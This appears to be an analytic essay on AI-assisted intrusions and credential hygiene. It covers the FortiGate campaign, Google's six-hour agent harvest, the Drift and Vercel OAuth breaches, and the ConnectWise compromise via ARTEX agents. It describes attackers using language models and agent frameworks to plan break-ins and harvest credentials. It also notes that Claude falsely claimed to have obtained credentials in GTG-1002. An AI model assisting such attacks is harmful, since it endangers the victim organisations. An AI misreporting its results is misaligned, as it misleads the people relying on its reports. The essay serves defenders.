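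A weak password on a FortiGate firewall gave the attacker access to its configuration file, which contains a map of the network, administrators' credentials and the passwords of employees who connect remotely, in a form that an attacker can recover. The attacker used scripts written with AI help to decrypt and sort these files, then logged in to the networks behind the firewalls. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete credential database from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network's accounts. In at least one, the most powerful administrator account's password was either weak or the same as one in the firewall's file.

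The attacker also targeted backup servers, which typically store highly privileged credentials. Someone who controls the backups can destroy them before encrypting a company's files for ransom. Amazon describes the targeting as preparation for ransomware but does not report that the attacker deployed any.

AI played a different role here than in GTG-1002. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to write software, produce commands and draw up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems the attacker had not yet been able to access. The attacker decided when to consult the models and what to do with their answers, and used ordinary scripts for mass scanning. Much of this was closer to having a programmer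 and adviser on call than to using an AI agent as defined so far.

That help was less effective against better-protected targets. AWS found notes in which the attacker recorded repeated failures because victims had patched the service, closed the necessary port or installed a version without the flaw. The attacker had already entered one organisation but described its important systems in the notes as "well-protected". The attacker could not repair a failed exploit or improvise when a plan no longer matched the network, and moved on to easier targets.

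Moving on makes sense in the cost model, because when the next attempt costs almost nothing, spending a week on a difficult victim means giving up hundreds of easy ones. Modest defences are therefore more valuable against this kind of attacker than against GTG-1002, which wanted the particular targets it had picked. But when one company becomes harder to attack, the attacker spends the time on others, so total harm may fall by less than that company's losses do.

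Amazon's evidence is unusually direct because the attacker was careless. Investigators found a publicly accessible server holding the attack plans, the victims' configurations and the source code of the tools. They based their conclusion that AI had written much of the code partly on its style, such as comments that only repeated a function's name. But more careful attackers may also be more skilled, so Amazon's finding that AI didn't help much against good defences may not apply to them.

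No one knows how many firewalls the same person would have opened without AI, since criminals have long scanned the internet and tried common passwords. AWS judges that the volume and variety of the tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team. That is a reasonable inference from the code, but it isn't a comparison with a similar attacker who had no AI. Amazon shared indicators with partners and says it reduced the attacker's effectiveness, but it doesn't claim to have ended the campaign.

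The case clearly supports security basics, but only weakly supports removing unused grants and orphaned accounts. By credential hygiene, Amazon mostly means unique passwords, multi-factor login and checks for reused passwords, which would have stopped the first step. Deleting every stale grant would not protect a firewall from a guessed password. Amazon also recommends reviewing and rotating service account credentials, especially those for backups, which would have mattered later in the attack. The attacker's own notes support Amazon's advice to patch as well.

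### Google's six-hour harvest

In GTG-1002, people had to work hard to build the framework. A criminal group seems to have overcome that difficulty in an afternoon during the second quarter of 2026. Google's threat intelligence group reported the case in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 8 September 2026.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and built a multi-agent system there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The system scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials from other organisations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses without manual intervention. The traffic looked legitimate because it came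 from the first victim's addresses. The attacker obtained thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that after compromising the cloud infrastructure, the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. ITPro's opening sentence is less clear, and could suggest that AI agents also carried out the original break-in within that time. The six hours presumably exclude the time spent writing the playbooks, which already existed. None of these accounts explains how the attacker got into the cloud environment, so a forgotten credential is only one possibility.

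They also don't separate the time spent building tools from the time spent running them. If the attacker spent five hours building and one hour harvesting, the next harvest would take an hour. If building took only ten minutes, the next harvest would take nearly as long as the first attack. Running time matters more to defenders because it is how long they have to notice an attack by someone whose tools are ready.

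The earlier model treated the cost of an attempt as a single number, but part of it is the fixed cost of building the framework, spread over every target. Suppose a group spends $60,000 building a framework by hand and uses it on 30 targets, which adds $2,000 to the cost of each attempt. If a chatbot cuts the building cost to $300, it adds only $10. An attempt on Larkfield's forgotten booking grant, worth $50 on average, would lose money with the $2,000 added and make money with the $10. For a group with 100,000 targets, even the $60,000 framework would add only 60 cents to each attempt, so cheap building helps small groups most. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks, so some groups may not need to build one at all.

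### Harvested credentials and used ones

The six-hour campaign collected thousands of credentials, but the press accounts do not report how many worked or were used. In GTG-1002, Claude often claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the number that worked in this campaign may be well below the number collected.

Google also found a separate server running Recon, which CyberInsider (2026) describes as a dashboard for organising and validating more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Nothing in these reports connects the server to the six-hour campaign.

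At the invented figure of 30 minutes per key used earlier, one person would need 11,900 hours, or almost six years of full-time work, to test all of Recon's secrets and see what each one opened. Two hundred agents making a combined 2,400 attempts an hour would finish in ten hours. If every owner rotated secrets every 90 days and the attacker worked through them in random order, rotation would replace about 98% of the secrets before the person got to them, but fewer than 1% before the agents did.

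This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since a simple script can check whether a key works, and a sensible thief would start with the most promising ones. But it shows how most credentials in a large harvest used to be protected because nobody had time to look at them all. The average delay before use, which determined how well rotation worked for Larkfield's invoice key, depends on how quickly attackers can work through the harvest.

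An attacker can also profit without investigating every credential. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a group Google calls UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 another attacker used an exposed GitHub token to run costly graphics processors at the victim's expense. Neither scheme requires anyone to read stolen mail or negotiate a ransom, so the $1,000 of human labour that the earlier model added to each successful break-in would be far too high for them.

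These accounts also leave open what ended the six-hour campaign, if anything did. Mandiant investigators traced it, and Google has not named the victim. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002, but AI companies may not be able to stop similar campaigns in future, because they don't see the prompts when attackers run downloadable open-weight models themselves. Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of running such models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

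SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen a pipeline that both discovers unknown flaws and exploits them without people. The narrower claim fits better with the six-hour case, where agents did run the scanning and harvesting by themselves. Two months later, Google described an attack as fully automated. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Such an attack makes detection more valuable, provided that someone responds before it finishes.

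### Skill, speed and the number of targets

The three cases don't establish a trend in scale, because the first is counted in targets (30), the second in devices (600) and the third in credentials (thousands). One organisation can own a dozen firewalls and thousands of credentials, so the third campaign may have affected fewer organisations than the second. The campaigns also had different attackers with different aims, and a spy agency that wants access to 30 particular organisations has no reason to attack 600 random ones.

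| | GTG-1002 | FortiGate campaign | Six-hour harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Well-resourced state group | Individual or small group of modest skill | Criminals of unknown skill |
| Way in | Software flaw, in the example described | Weak passwords without a second factor | Unknown |
| Work left to people | Building the framework, approving steps, checking results | Directing the attack and acting on AI plans | Supplying the prompt and playbooks |
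| Evidence | The supplier's own logs | The attacker's exposed server | Investigation of the intrusion |

AI lowered the skill needed for some tasks more than others. The FortiGate attacker, who had modest ability, could write enough working software to attack firewalls around the world but still couldn't get past a patched server. GTG-1002 did break into some major organisations, but it had a professional team behind the agents. These cases give good reason to think that AI lets weak attackers reach more people, but much less evidence that it lets them defeat good defences. However, models have improved a great deal since early 2026, so the FortiGate attacker's failures are a poor guide to what a similar person could do with a current model.

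Headlines overstate the evidence on speed. Google's case took under six hours, but there is no comparison with a human team doing the same job. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". His forecast is reasonable, given how many intrusions he sees, though CyberInsider notes that even in this case the techniques were familiar.

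The best-supported change is that each target takes less human labour. Klein thought the agents in GTG-1002 did the work of about ten people, Amazon thought one person or a very small group had produced tools that would normally take a whole team, and the attacker in Google's case left the agents to fix their own problems. These are all estimates by the companies that reported the cases, and any of them could overstate what the AI did. Still, they come from three different kinds of evidence and all imply a lower cost per attempt, which is the first premise of the argument for credential hygiene.

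The three campaigns provide much less support for the rest of the argument. Investigators did not report that an unused OAuth grant or an orphaned service account had let the attacker in during any of them. The known ways in were a software flaw and guessable passwords, which are better addressed by patching and multi-factor login. The attackers then used stolen credentials to move from one system to many others.

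## The Vercel breach and the Salesloft Drift thefts

Attackers did use OAuth grants to reach their victims in the August 2025 thefts from customers of Salesloft's Drift and the April 2026 breach of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Both cases look like good evidence for cleaning up old grants, if the grants were old. They are evidence about faster attackers only if the attackers used AI or something else that reduces the time, effort or money an attempt takes.

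### One supplier's tokens, 700 customers

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Customers can connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep records of their clients, deals and support requests. Salesloft holds the tokens for those connections. According to Salesloft's summary of Mandiant's investigation, quoted by SecurityWeek (2025), an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded content from several code repositories. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

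*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the case (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce data, including support cases, and then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google believes the attacker mainly wanted credentials. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, or about 64 for each day of the campaign.

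On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, so the 700 grants did not have to be tracked down individually. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. But the attacker also had tokens for the Drift Email feature, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens too, so they had apparently stayed valid for about eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working. Salesforce said in a 7 September update, quoted by the trade site Salesforce Ben, that it had restored Salesloft's other integrations but was keeping Drift disabled "until further notice".

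Removing unused grants would have protected any company that had stopped using Drift without disconnecting it, but nobody has published how many such companies there were. The software company Elastic (2025) was still using Drift when it found that the attack had exposed one of its email accounts. A company in that position had no reason to remove the grant, but it could have reduced the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and keeping passwords and keys out of support cases.

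CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* mentions AI in its headline because Drift is an AI product. Google's report does not mention the attacker using AI. The names the attacker's software left in the logs include ordinary Python libraries and "Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a script that worked through one organisation after another. A script suits this job because Salesforce keeps its standard records in much the same form for every customer. A competent programmer could have written it without a language model, though the attacker may have used one.

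The attacker saved work mainly by stealing the tokens all at once. If breaking into Salesloft cost $70,000 (an invented figure), that would add only $100 to the cost of attacking each of 700 customers. Attackers could therefore keep the cost per target low by breaching a well-chosen supplier, even before AI agents were any good at hacking.

### From a game cheat to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. Its customers give it their environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys for other services.

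The breach began at Context.ai, which sells AI agents. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company released AI Office Suite, a product for individual users, in June 2025. The product's agents could build documents and presentations and, if the user allowed it, act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer.

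In February 2026, an infostealer called Lumma infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox, according to *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) by Hudson Rock, which tracks such malware. Infostealers copy saved passwords and tokens from a computer. Lumma took the employee's credentials for Google Workspace and several developer services.

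In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down its consumer product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

According to the bulletin from Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through that reached the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into one of Vercel's environments and listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel has not explained how access through an office tool gave the attacker control of an entire account.

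The bulletin doesn't date any of these steps. Its update log runs from 19 April, when Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that others could search for it, to 16 October, when Vercel closed the incident. Vercel first found a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a "small number" more, but has not published a count. Vercel also warned that the theft at Context.ai might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

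Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) attributes much of the damage to Vercel's default at the time, which treated every new variable as non-sensitive. A developer with 30 secrets had to mark each one as sensitive to protect them all. Vercel now lists "stronger defaults" among its improvements.

Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project doesn't cancel the secrets stored in it. A stolen database password, for example, still opens the database after the project is deleted. Customers therefore had to rotate the secrets before deleting the project.

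Vercel's bulletin may have come too late for some customers. One customer reported on X that OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April, nine days before the bulletin, about a leaked key that the customer said had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single report and not as proof that Vercel knew about the breach by then.

### Mistakes in the retellings

Trend Micro published its first analysis on 20 April and said the attack began in June 2024, 22 months before Vercel disclosed it. It marked this date as confirmed, even though Context.ai did not release the product until a year later. The next day Trend Micro corrected its account to say that the attack began in February 2026 and lasted about two months.

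The correction greatly changes the value of reviewing grants. At least one yearly review is bound to happen while an attacker has access for 22 months, but the chance is only one in six if the access lasts two months.

The corrected version still marks the Lumma infection as confirmed, citing Hudson Rock, CyberScoop and Context.ai. But Context.ai's statement doesn't mention an infection, and CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* credits the finding to Hudson Rock. Hudson Rock is therefore the only source, and it calls the infection only the "likely" origin. It infers this because its database contains a single infection at Context.ai, a month before the intrusion. This is decent circumstantial evidence, but Hudson Rock sells alerts about such infections, and Context.ai's intruder could have used a route that the database doesn't cover.

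Hudson Rock also cites the infected employee's visits to settings pages on Vercel's website as a link to the breach. The addresses it lists belong to Context.ai's own projects, which Vercel hosted. Access to those pages would expose Context.ai's secrets, but wouldn't by itself let an attacker into Vercel's internal systems.

The attacker's identity is also uncertain. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered the stolen data for sale. Hudson Rock attributes the attack to that group, but Austin Larsen, who co-wrote Google's Drift report, thinks the seller is probably an imposter.

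### Did speed point to AI?

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, wrote on X that he considered the attackers highly sophisticated and, "I strongly suspect, significantly accelerated by AI". He cited their "surprising velocity" and detailed understanding of Vercel. The company's bulletin calls the attacker sophisticated for much the same reasons, but doesn't mention the attacker using AI. Vercel hasn't published how long any step took or how many requests the attacker made per minute, so outsiders can't judge how surprising the speed was.

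Trend Micro describes four kinds of evidence that could support Rauch's suspicion:

- The attacker listed resources faster than a person could, although Trend Micro accepts that scripts would account for some of this.
- The queries used Vercel's own terminology without any obvious earlier reconnaissance.
- The attacker changed approach smoothly after errors and rate limits.
- Phishing messages or support tickets read as though an insider had written them.

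Smooth recovery from unexpected errors would probably be the most informative sign of AI use, since a simple script tends to stop or repeat the same mistake. Vercel has not published evidence of such recovery. Trend Micro concedes that inferring AI from velocity is "inherently interpretive", yet it lists AI-accelerated methods among three reasons the breach is significant. That seems to give one executive's suspicion too much weight.

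A later statement from Rauch suggests a more ordinary explanation. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* reports that Vercel and its partners had by then analysed nearly a petabyte of logs. Rauch said the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that threat intelligence pointed to malware that searched for keys to Vercel accounts and other services. The logs showed a "repeated pattern" in which the attacker, after obtaining such keys, made rapid, comprehensive requests aimed at non-sensitive variables. Someone who had already done this to several accounts would know the product well and have a script ready.

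Prepared human attackers can also be very fast. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes a human operator who broke in through a flaw in Marimo, a programming notebook for Python. Eight seconds later, the operator reached a bastion, a server that controls access to an internal network.

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used AI, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 90% of attackers using AI would move as fast as Vercel's attacker did, and so would 80% of attackers using good scripts. Someone who thought AI involvement was 50% likely before learning of the speed should then raise that estimate to only 53%.

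The published evidence doesn't show that AI made the Vercel breach faster or cheaper. Rauch may still be right, since a model that only helped write a script would leave few traces in Vercel's logs, and the FortiGate attacker was using commercial language models two months earlier.

Defenders have to respond to the attackers' speed, whatever caused it. The security company Tanium, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), concluded that defenders' work shifts from prevention towards quickly finding out what an intruder has reached and limiting the damage. That advice goes too far if companies neglect prevention as a result, because Vercel's attacker depended on a permission that Vercel could have refused.

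### Stale, excessive or unapproved

"Stale grant" is a poor label for the Vercel employee's permission. A grant can also be excessive, meaning that it allows more than its purpose requires, or unapproved, meaning that nobody with the authority to accept the risk has agreed to it. A single grant can have all three problems.

Nobody has published when the employee last used AI Office Suite. Vercel's bulletin describes it as a tool "used by a Vercel employee", which could mean regular use or a single use in 2025. The grant had no further purpose after Context.ai closed the product in March 2026, but the intruder had already copied the tokens by then, so the grant may have become stale only after the theft.

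The evidence that the grant was excessive is better. "Allow All" is a lot of access for a tool that makes presentations, though an agent meant to act across someone's applications needs more than a calendar tool like Joan's. The "Allow All" description comes from Context.ai, which has an interest in shifting blame to Vercel, and neither company has published the exact list of permissions.

The Hacker News reports that nobody outside Vercel knows whether the company had approved the tool. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant these permissions. But a setting that lets every employee connect any application doesn't mean anyone at Vercel reviewed this one and accepted the risk.

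| Condition | Vercel employee's grant | Customers' Drift grants | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Unknown before March 2026, yes afterwards | Unknown for most, no at Elastic | Cancel the grant when use stops or the product closes |
| Excessive | Probably | Not reported | Narrow the permissions or block broad ones |
| Unapproved | Unclear | Not reported | Require approval before an employee can connect the tool |
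| In regular use | Unclear | Yes at Elastic | Watch for unusual activity and be ready to revoke quickly |

Looking only for stale grants would miss grants that are excessive but widely used. This is a growing problem with AI tools, because an agent is more useful when it can read someone's mail, edit their files and book their meetings. Both suppliers in these cases sold AI products, and AI contributed to the Vercel breach most clearly by giving an employee a reason to grant so much access.

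### Would a review have come in time?

Context.ai launched the product in June 2025 and found the intruder in March 2026, so the grant was at most about ten months old when the intruder copied the token. A company that reviews its grants yearly might not have looked at it yet.

Suppose the employee tried the tool once in mid-October, then forgot about it, and the theft happened in mid-March. A yearly review on a random date would have had a 42% chance of falling in those five months. Monthly reviews would have given Vercel about five chances to remove the grant. A rule that automatically cancels grants after 90 days without use would have removed it in mid-January.

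But if the employee used the tool every week, a review that looked only for unused grants would have left this one in place, no matter how often the review ran. The 90-day rule could also have failed if the employee had forgotten the tool but its agents kept fetching documents in the background, because the grant would still have looked active. A reviewer who also checked permissions might have noticed "Allow All" in either case.

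After the theft, there was much less time to remove the grant. For a thief who holds the token and takes a week on average to use it, the yearly rate in the removal formula is about 52, compared with 0.1 or 2 in the earlier examples. If the theft falls at a random point in the review cycle and the next review always removes the grant, the thief uses the token before the grant is removed in 98% of cases with yearly reviews, 77% with monthly reviews, and 7% with an automatic daily check.

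The one-week delay is a guess. Trend Micro puts the first use of the token in March, but neither company's statement gives a date. If the thief used the token within an hour of stealing it, even a daily check would nearly always have been too late.

A daily check also needs a reason to cancel the grant. The product's closure would have been a good one, if Vercel had known that an employee had connected the product. Context.ai was better placed to act because it knew about both the intrusion and the closure. It could have tried to revoke every user's tokens when it shut the product down, much as Salesloft and Salesforce did for Drift, but its statement doesn't mention doing so. Hudson Rock argues that an even earlier step, revoking the infected employee's credentials immediately, would have prevented the whole attack, which is plausible if the infection was how the attackers got in.

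Vercel's best opportunity to stop the thief came when the employee clicked "Allow All". A rule against giving broad permissions to tools the company hasn't vetted would have worked however fast the thief was, and whether the employee used the tool daily or never opened it again. The drawback is that employees have to wait for approval and somebody has to read their requests. The improvements listed in Vercel's bulletin concern customers' environment variables and activity logs, and don't mention any change to which tools its own employees may connect.

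## The ConnectWise compromise of October 2026

### Why a backup service can read everyone's mail

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for small and mid-sized companies. Its Cloud Backup product copies a customer's email, files and Teams chats from Microsoft 365 for recovery after an accidental deletion or a ransomware attack. ConnectWise says more than 100,000 providers use its platform, each of which may look after dozens or hundreds of customers (Zorz, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*).

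Cloud Backup has to work without anyone signing in, so an administrator at each customer approves broad permissions for it, and the application gets a service principal in that customer's tenant. It needs to read everything it copies and write whatever it restores. That is far more access than Joan's booking tool has, but it isn't clearly excessive, because a backup service can't work with much less.

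Like the vendor of the booking tool, ConnectWise held the application's credential in its own tenant. That credential alone gave access to every tenant where an administrator had approved the application. Customers could not have leaked it, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), which summarises the findings of Huntress, a company that monitors smaller businesses for intruders.

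### Two weeks in October

Someone had this credential by the morning of 15 October. The October coverage doesn't explain how they got it, but it gives a fairly detailed timeline (times in UTC).

- 10 to 14 October: Attackers tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. They failed more than 151,000 times, according to Microsoft's figures in Kapko (2026), *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. No guess succeeded.
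- 15 October, 03:44: In one customer's tenant, a ConnectWise application for managing Teams made itself a Global Administrator, the most powerful role there. A script then added new secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications. The whole sequence took about five minutes.
- 15 October, 06:13 to 08:34: Someone used the stolen Cloud Backup credential to sign in to one customer's tenant after another, a few seconds apart.
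- 17 October: ConnectWise found unauthorised access to its application identities and suspended Cloud Backup and two services connected to it.
- 21 October: Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026).
- 28 October: ConnectWise finished restoring the service.

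Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, says ConnectWise first noticed something wrong on 15 October, while McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*, says 16 October. Either way, attackers had held the credential for about two days when the company shut the service down.

Huntress did not link the five-minute episode to the later sign-ins, because it came two and a half hours earlier and the log contained no source address. Microsoft has since said the attackers controlled several ConnectWise applications, which makes a connection more likely.

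### An old method and a new tool

Storm-0940 has stolen data since at least 2021. Before it had AI agents, it got in by trying likely passwords on many accounts or by exploiting flaws in internet-facing systems. Once inside a tenant, it added its own credentials to existing OAuth applications and used them to read mail. Resetting users' passwords wouldn't have ended this access, because the credentials belonged to applications the company trusted.

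ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. It coordinates a team of AI agents that survey a target, look for ways in and copy data out, with little human involvement. The agents use a shared graph to record the systems and weaknesses they find. ARTEX can use any AI model. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that ARTEX's developer released it on GitHub as open-source software earlier in 2026.

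Attackers soon adopted ARTEX. Investigators linked it to break-ins at South Korean financial institutions, and other attackers have used it to search public code for secrets. On 8 October, the developer wrote that ARTEX was meant for research and for companies testing their own systems, and that there would be no more public versions. Storm-0940 had been using it since at least September, and the sweep through ConnectWise's customers came a week after the announcement.

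In the earlier cost model, a group paid $60,000 to build a framework by hand or $300 to build one with a chatbot, but ARTEX was free. Since ARTEX works with any model, no single AI company can end an ARTEX campaign the way Anthropic ended GTG-1002. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes how the operator behind the South Korean intrusions used DeepSeek for the first pass at a target and GLM, another Chinese model, to check the work for gaps. Microsoft doesn't link that operator to Storm-0940.

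Microsoft says Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. It says "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", without giving a number. In several cases, this took less than three hours from first targeting. That is similar to the one to four hours Claude needed for a break-in in Anthropic's example from 2025. The coverage doesn't compare this with Storm-0940's speed before ARTEX, which would better show what the tool changed.

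### What the numbers count

The best-known figure from the case is 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which Microsoft uses twice, as Kapko's article shows. Microsoft gives it as the peak rate of failed password guesses in the days before the ConnectWise compromise. In describing the compromise itself, Microsoft also says that ARTEX let the group "reach" more than 2,250 tenants at that pace.

The second use is hard to reconcile with what Huntress saw. At 2,900 attempts a minute, trying each of 2,250 tenants once would take 47 seconds, but Huntress recorded sign-ins a few seconds apart over 141 minutes. If the attackers spread the tenants evenly over that time, they would have tried a new one every 3.8 seconds, or about 16 a minute, which fits Huntress's description. The higher rate therefore probably applies to the password guessing, although Microsoft can see sign-ins that Huntress can't, and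 there may have been faster bursts elsewhere.

The 2,900 figure is a peak even for the password guessing. The 151,000 failures over four days average about 26 a minute. Greig quotes Microsoft's finding that lockout responses made up nearly 98% of the activity. A locked account generally rejects every attempt, even with the right password, so perhaps only about 3,000 of the 151,000 attempts could have succeeded.

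Burke (2026) explains in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* that the group tried to access 2,250 tenants with ConnectWise's credentials. Microsoft has not said how many the group got into.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 151,000 | Failed password attempts at eight organisations, before the ConnectWise compromise |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants that Storm-0940 tried to access with ConnectWise's credentials |
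| More than 1,000 | Tenants where Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' servers |
| More than 300 | Those of Huntress's 1,000 where a sign-in appeared to succeed |
| "Multiple" | Customers where Microsoft saw the attackers go further, for example by changing credentials or roles |
| Unknown | Customers whose data the attackers stole |

Huntress's first count, on 16 October, was 162 tenants with confirmed sign-ins. The later figure of more than 300 is looser. Jonathan Semon, a Huntress analyst, told Burke that some of those tenants did not have the application, so a "success" did not always give the attacker access to anything.

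A successful sign-in doesn't prove theft either. Huntress examined one customer's audit log in detail and found no sign that anyone had opened mail or files. But the log doesn't record some kinds of reading, such as browsing the user directory.

Password guessing failed every time, whereas the attackers appeared to get into about 30% of the tenants that Huntress saw them attack with ConnectWise's credential. Automation had made each attempt almost effortless with both methods, but guessing still gained the attackers nothing because its chance of success was close to zero. Easier attempts are therefore much more dangerous when the attacker already holds a valid credential.

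### Scripts steered by an operator

Microsoft credits AI agents with much of the work. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the company's records as consistent with that account, but characterises the activity as scripted tooling steered by an operator. Both descriptions can be true, because agents often work by writing and running scripts. A script leaves much the same traces whether a person or an agent started it, so it isn't possible to tell from the traces how much of the speed came from AI.

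The password guessing didn't require AI. Storm-0940 was already guessing passwords before it had ARTEX, and an ordinary script can easily send 2,900 requests a minute. If agents were directing the guessing, they did it poorly. They kept trying accounts that were already locked, and 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failed attempts.

The sweep through ConnectWise's customers didn't need much judgement either. The sign-ins followed a fixed order, so Huntress suspected a script was working through a list. Presumably only the tenant changed from one request to the next. The thieves in the Drift case had attacked more than 700 organisations in a similar way a year earlier, with no reported use of AI.

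AI probably helped more with the next stage. According to Microsoft, agents in some tenants explored the directory, added credentials to applications and changed who held powerful roles. Tenants differ, so an attacker has to examine each one and decide what is worth changing, and an agent can do that in many tenants at once. Still, a script prepared in advance could have carried out the five-minute episode. Some of the activity may not have been hostile. In roughly 50 organisations, ConnectWise applications gave themselves administrator roles, and Huntress thinks this was probably ConnectWise's own automation.

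The wider campaign since September is stronger evidence that AI helped the attackers. Breaking into many different organisations, each with its own weaknesses, is skilled work that a fixed script does badly. If Microsoft is right that agents did this repeatedly in under three hours, AI saved Storm-0940 a lot of labour in that campaign. Microsoft sells security products and benefits if the threat looks new, but it has much better data on these sign-ins than anyone else.

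Microsoft stresses that agents can work at night and at weekends. The busiest day of password guessing, with more than 111,000 failures, was a Sunday, which is consistent with an agent but also with an ordinary script. The two known bursts of activity on 15 October, a Thursday, fell between 11:44 and 16:34 Beijing time. Those hours would suit an operator at work in China and resemble the office hours that Anthropic saw in GTG-1002, but two bursts are too few to establish a pattern.

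ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, also blamed speed. He says in Kovar (2026), *ConnectWise CTO*, that attacks now come in "microbursts of seconds" and that people reading logs can't keep up. This explanation is convenient for a company that has just had a breach, and only partly right. The attackers had about two days before the service went offline. If signing in to a tenant by hand took four minutes, three people working nonstop could have tried all 2,250 tenants in 50 hours. A shutdown on the evening of 15 October would have come too late to stop the sweep, but it could have cut short whatever the attackers did with that access over the next two days.

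### Who could have stopped it

ConnectWise could have stopped the attack at the source by keeping the credential safe. It has since replaced all its service keys, added monitoring and reviewed its code. Raissipour also said a couple of accounts in the company's test environment had lacked two-factor login, but he didn't say this was how the attackers got in.

More frequent rotation would have helped only if a replacement had come after the theft and before the sweep ended. If ConnectWise had replaced the credential every 24 hours and the thief had started using it immediately, the chance of a replacement during a 141-minute sweep would have been about 10%. Splitting customers among several credentials, each stored separately, might have done more. With 20 credentials, a thief who got one would have reached only a twentieth of the customers, provided the same break-in didn't expose the others.

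After the credential was stolen, ConnectWise was poorly placed to notice. A thief who has it signs in to the customer's tenant through Microsoft, not through ConnectWise's servers, and Raissipour says the company has no view into those tenants. Customers could see the sign-ins in their logs but couldn't replace the credential. Microsoft ran the sign-in service and could see the same application active in thousands of tenants at once.

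The sign-in addresses were a fairly clear warning sign, since the backup application normally signed in from Microsoft's own cloud and the thief used an address at a commercial hosting company. A rule that accepted the application only from its usual addresses would have blocked the thief's sign-ins, however fast they came. A rate limit would have been less suitable, because a backup service can legitimately access thousands of tenants in quick succession. But customers may not have been able to restrict the application by address. As of 2024, the access rules that Microsoft sold for service principals didn't cover a supplier's multi-tenant application.

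Microsoft says the attack did not result from a compromise or vulnerability in its own systems. That may well be true, but whether Microsoft should have let a backup application sign in from a rented server is a separate question. Restricting a supplier's application to a list of approved addresses for all customers would have a drawback, because a supplier that moved its servers without updating the list would cut off every customer's backups.

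Customers who no longer used the application could have removed it. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes a similar case at Progressive Computing, a provider in New York. One of its customers had a product from SkyKick, the company from which ConnectWise acquired Cloud Backup in 2024, and that product had already been disabled. This didn't prevent a break-in, because the product was not the affected application, but disabling unused products is the right habit.

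Such leftovers can be hard to find. The backup application was still registered under SkyKick's name two years after the acquisition, so an administrator looking through a list of applications might not recognize it as a ConnectWise product. This is a reason to record an owner and a purpose for each application, as Microsoft advises, rather than rely on its name.

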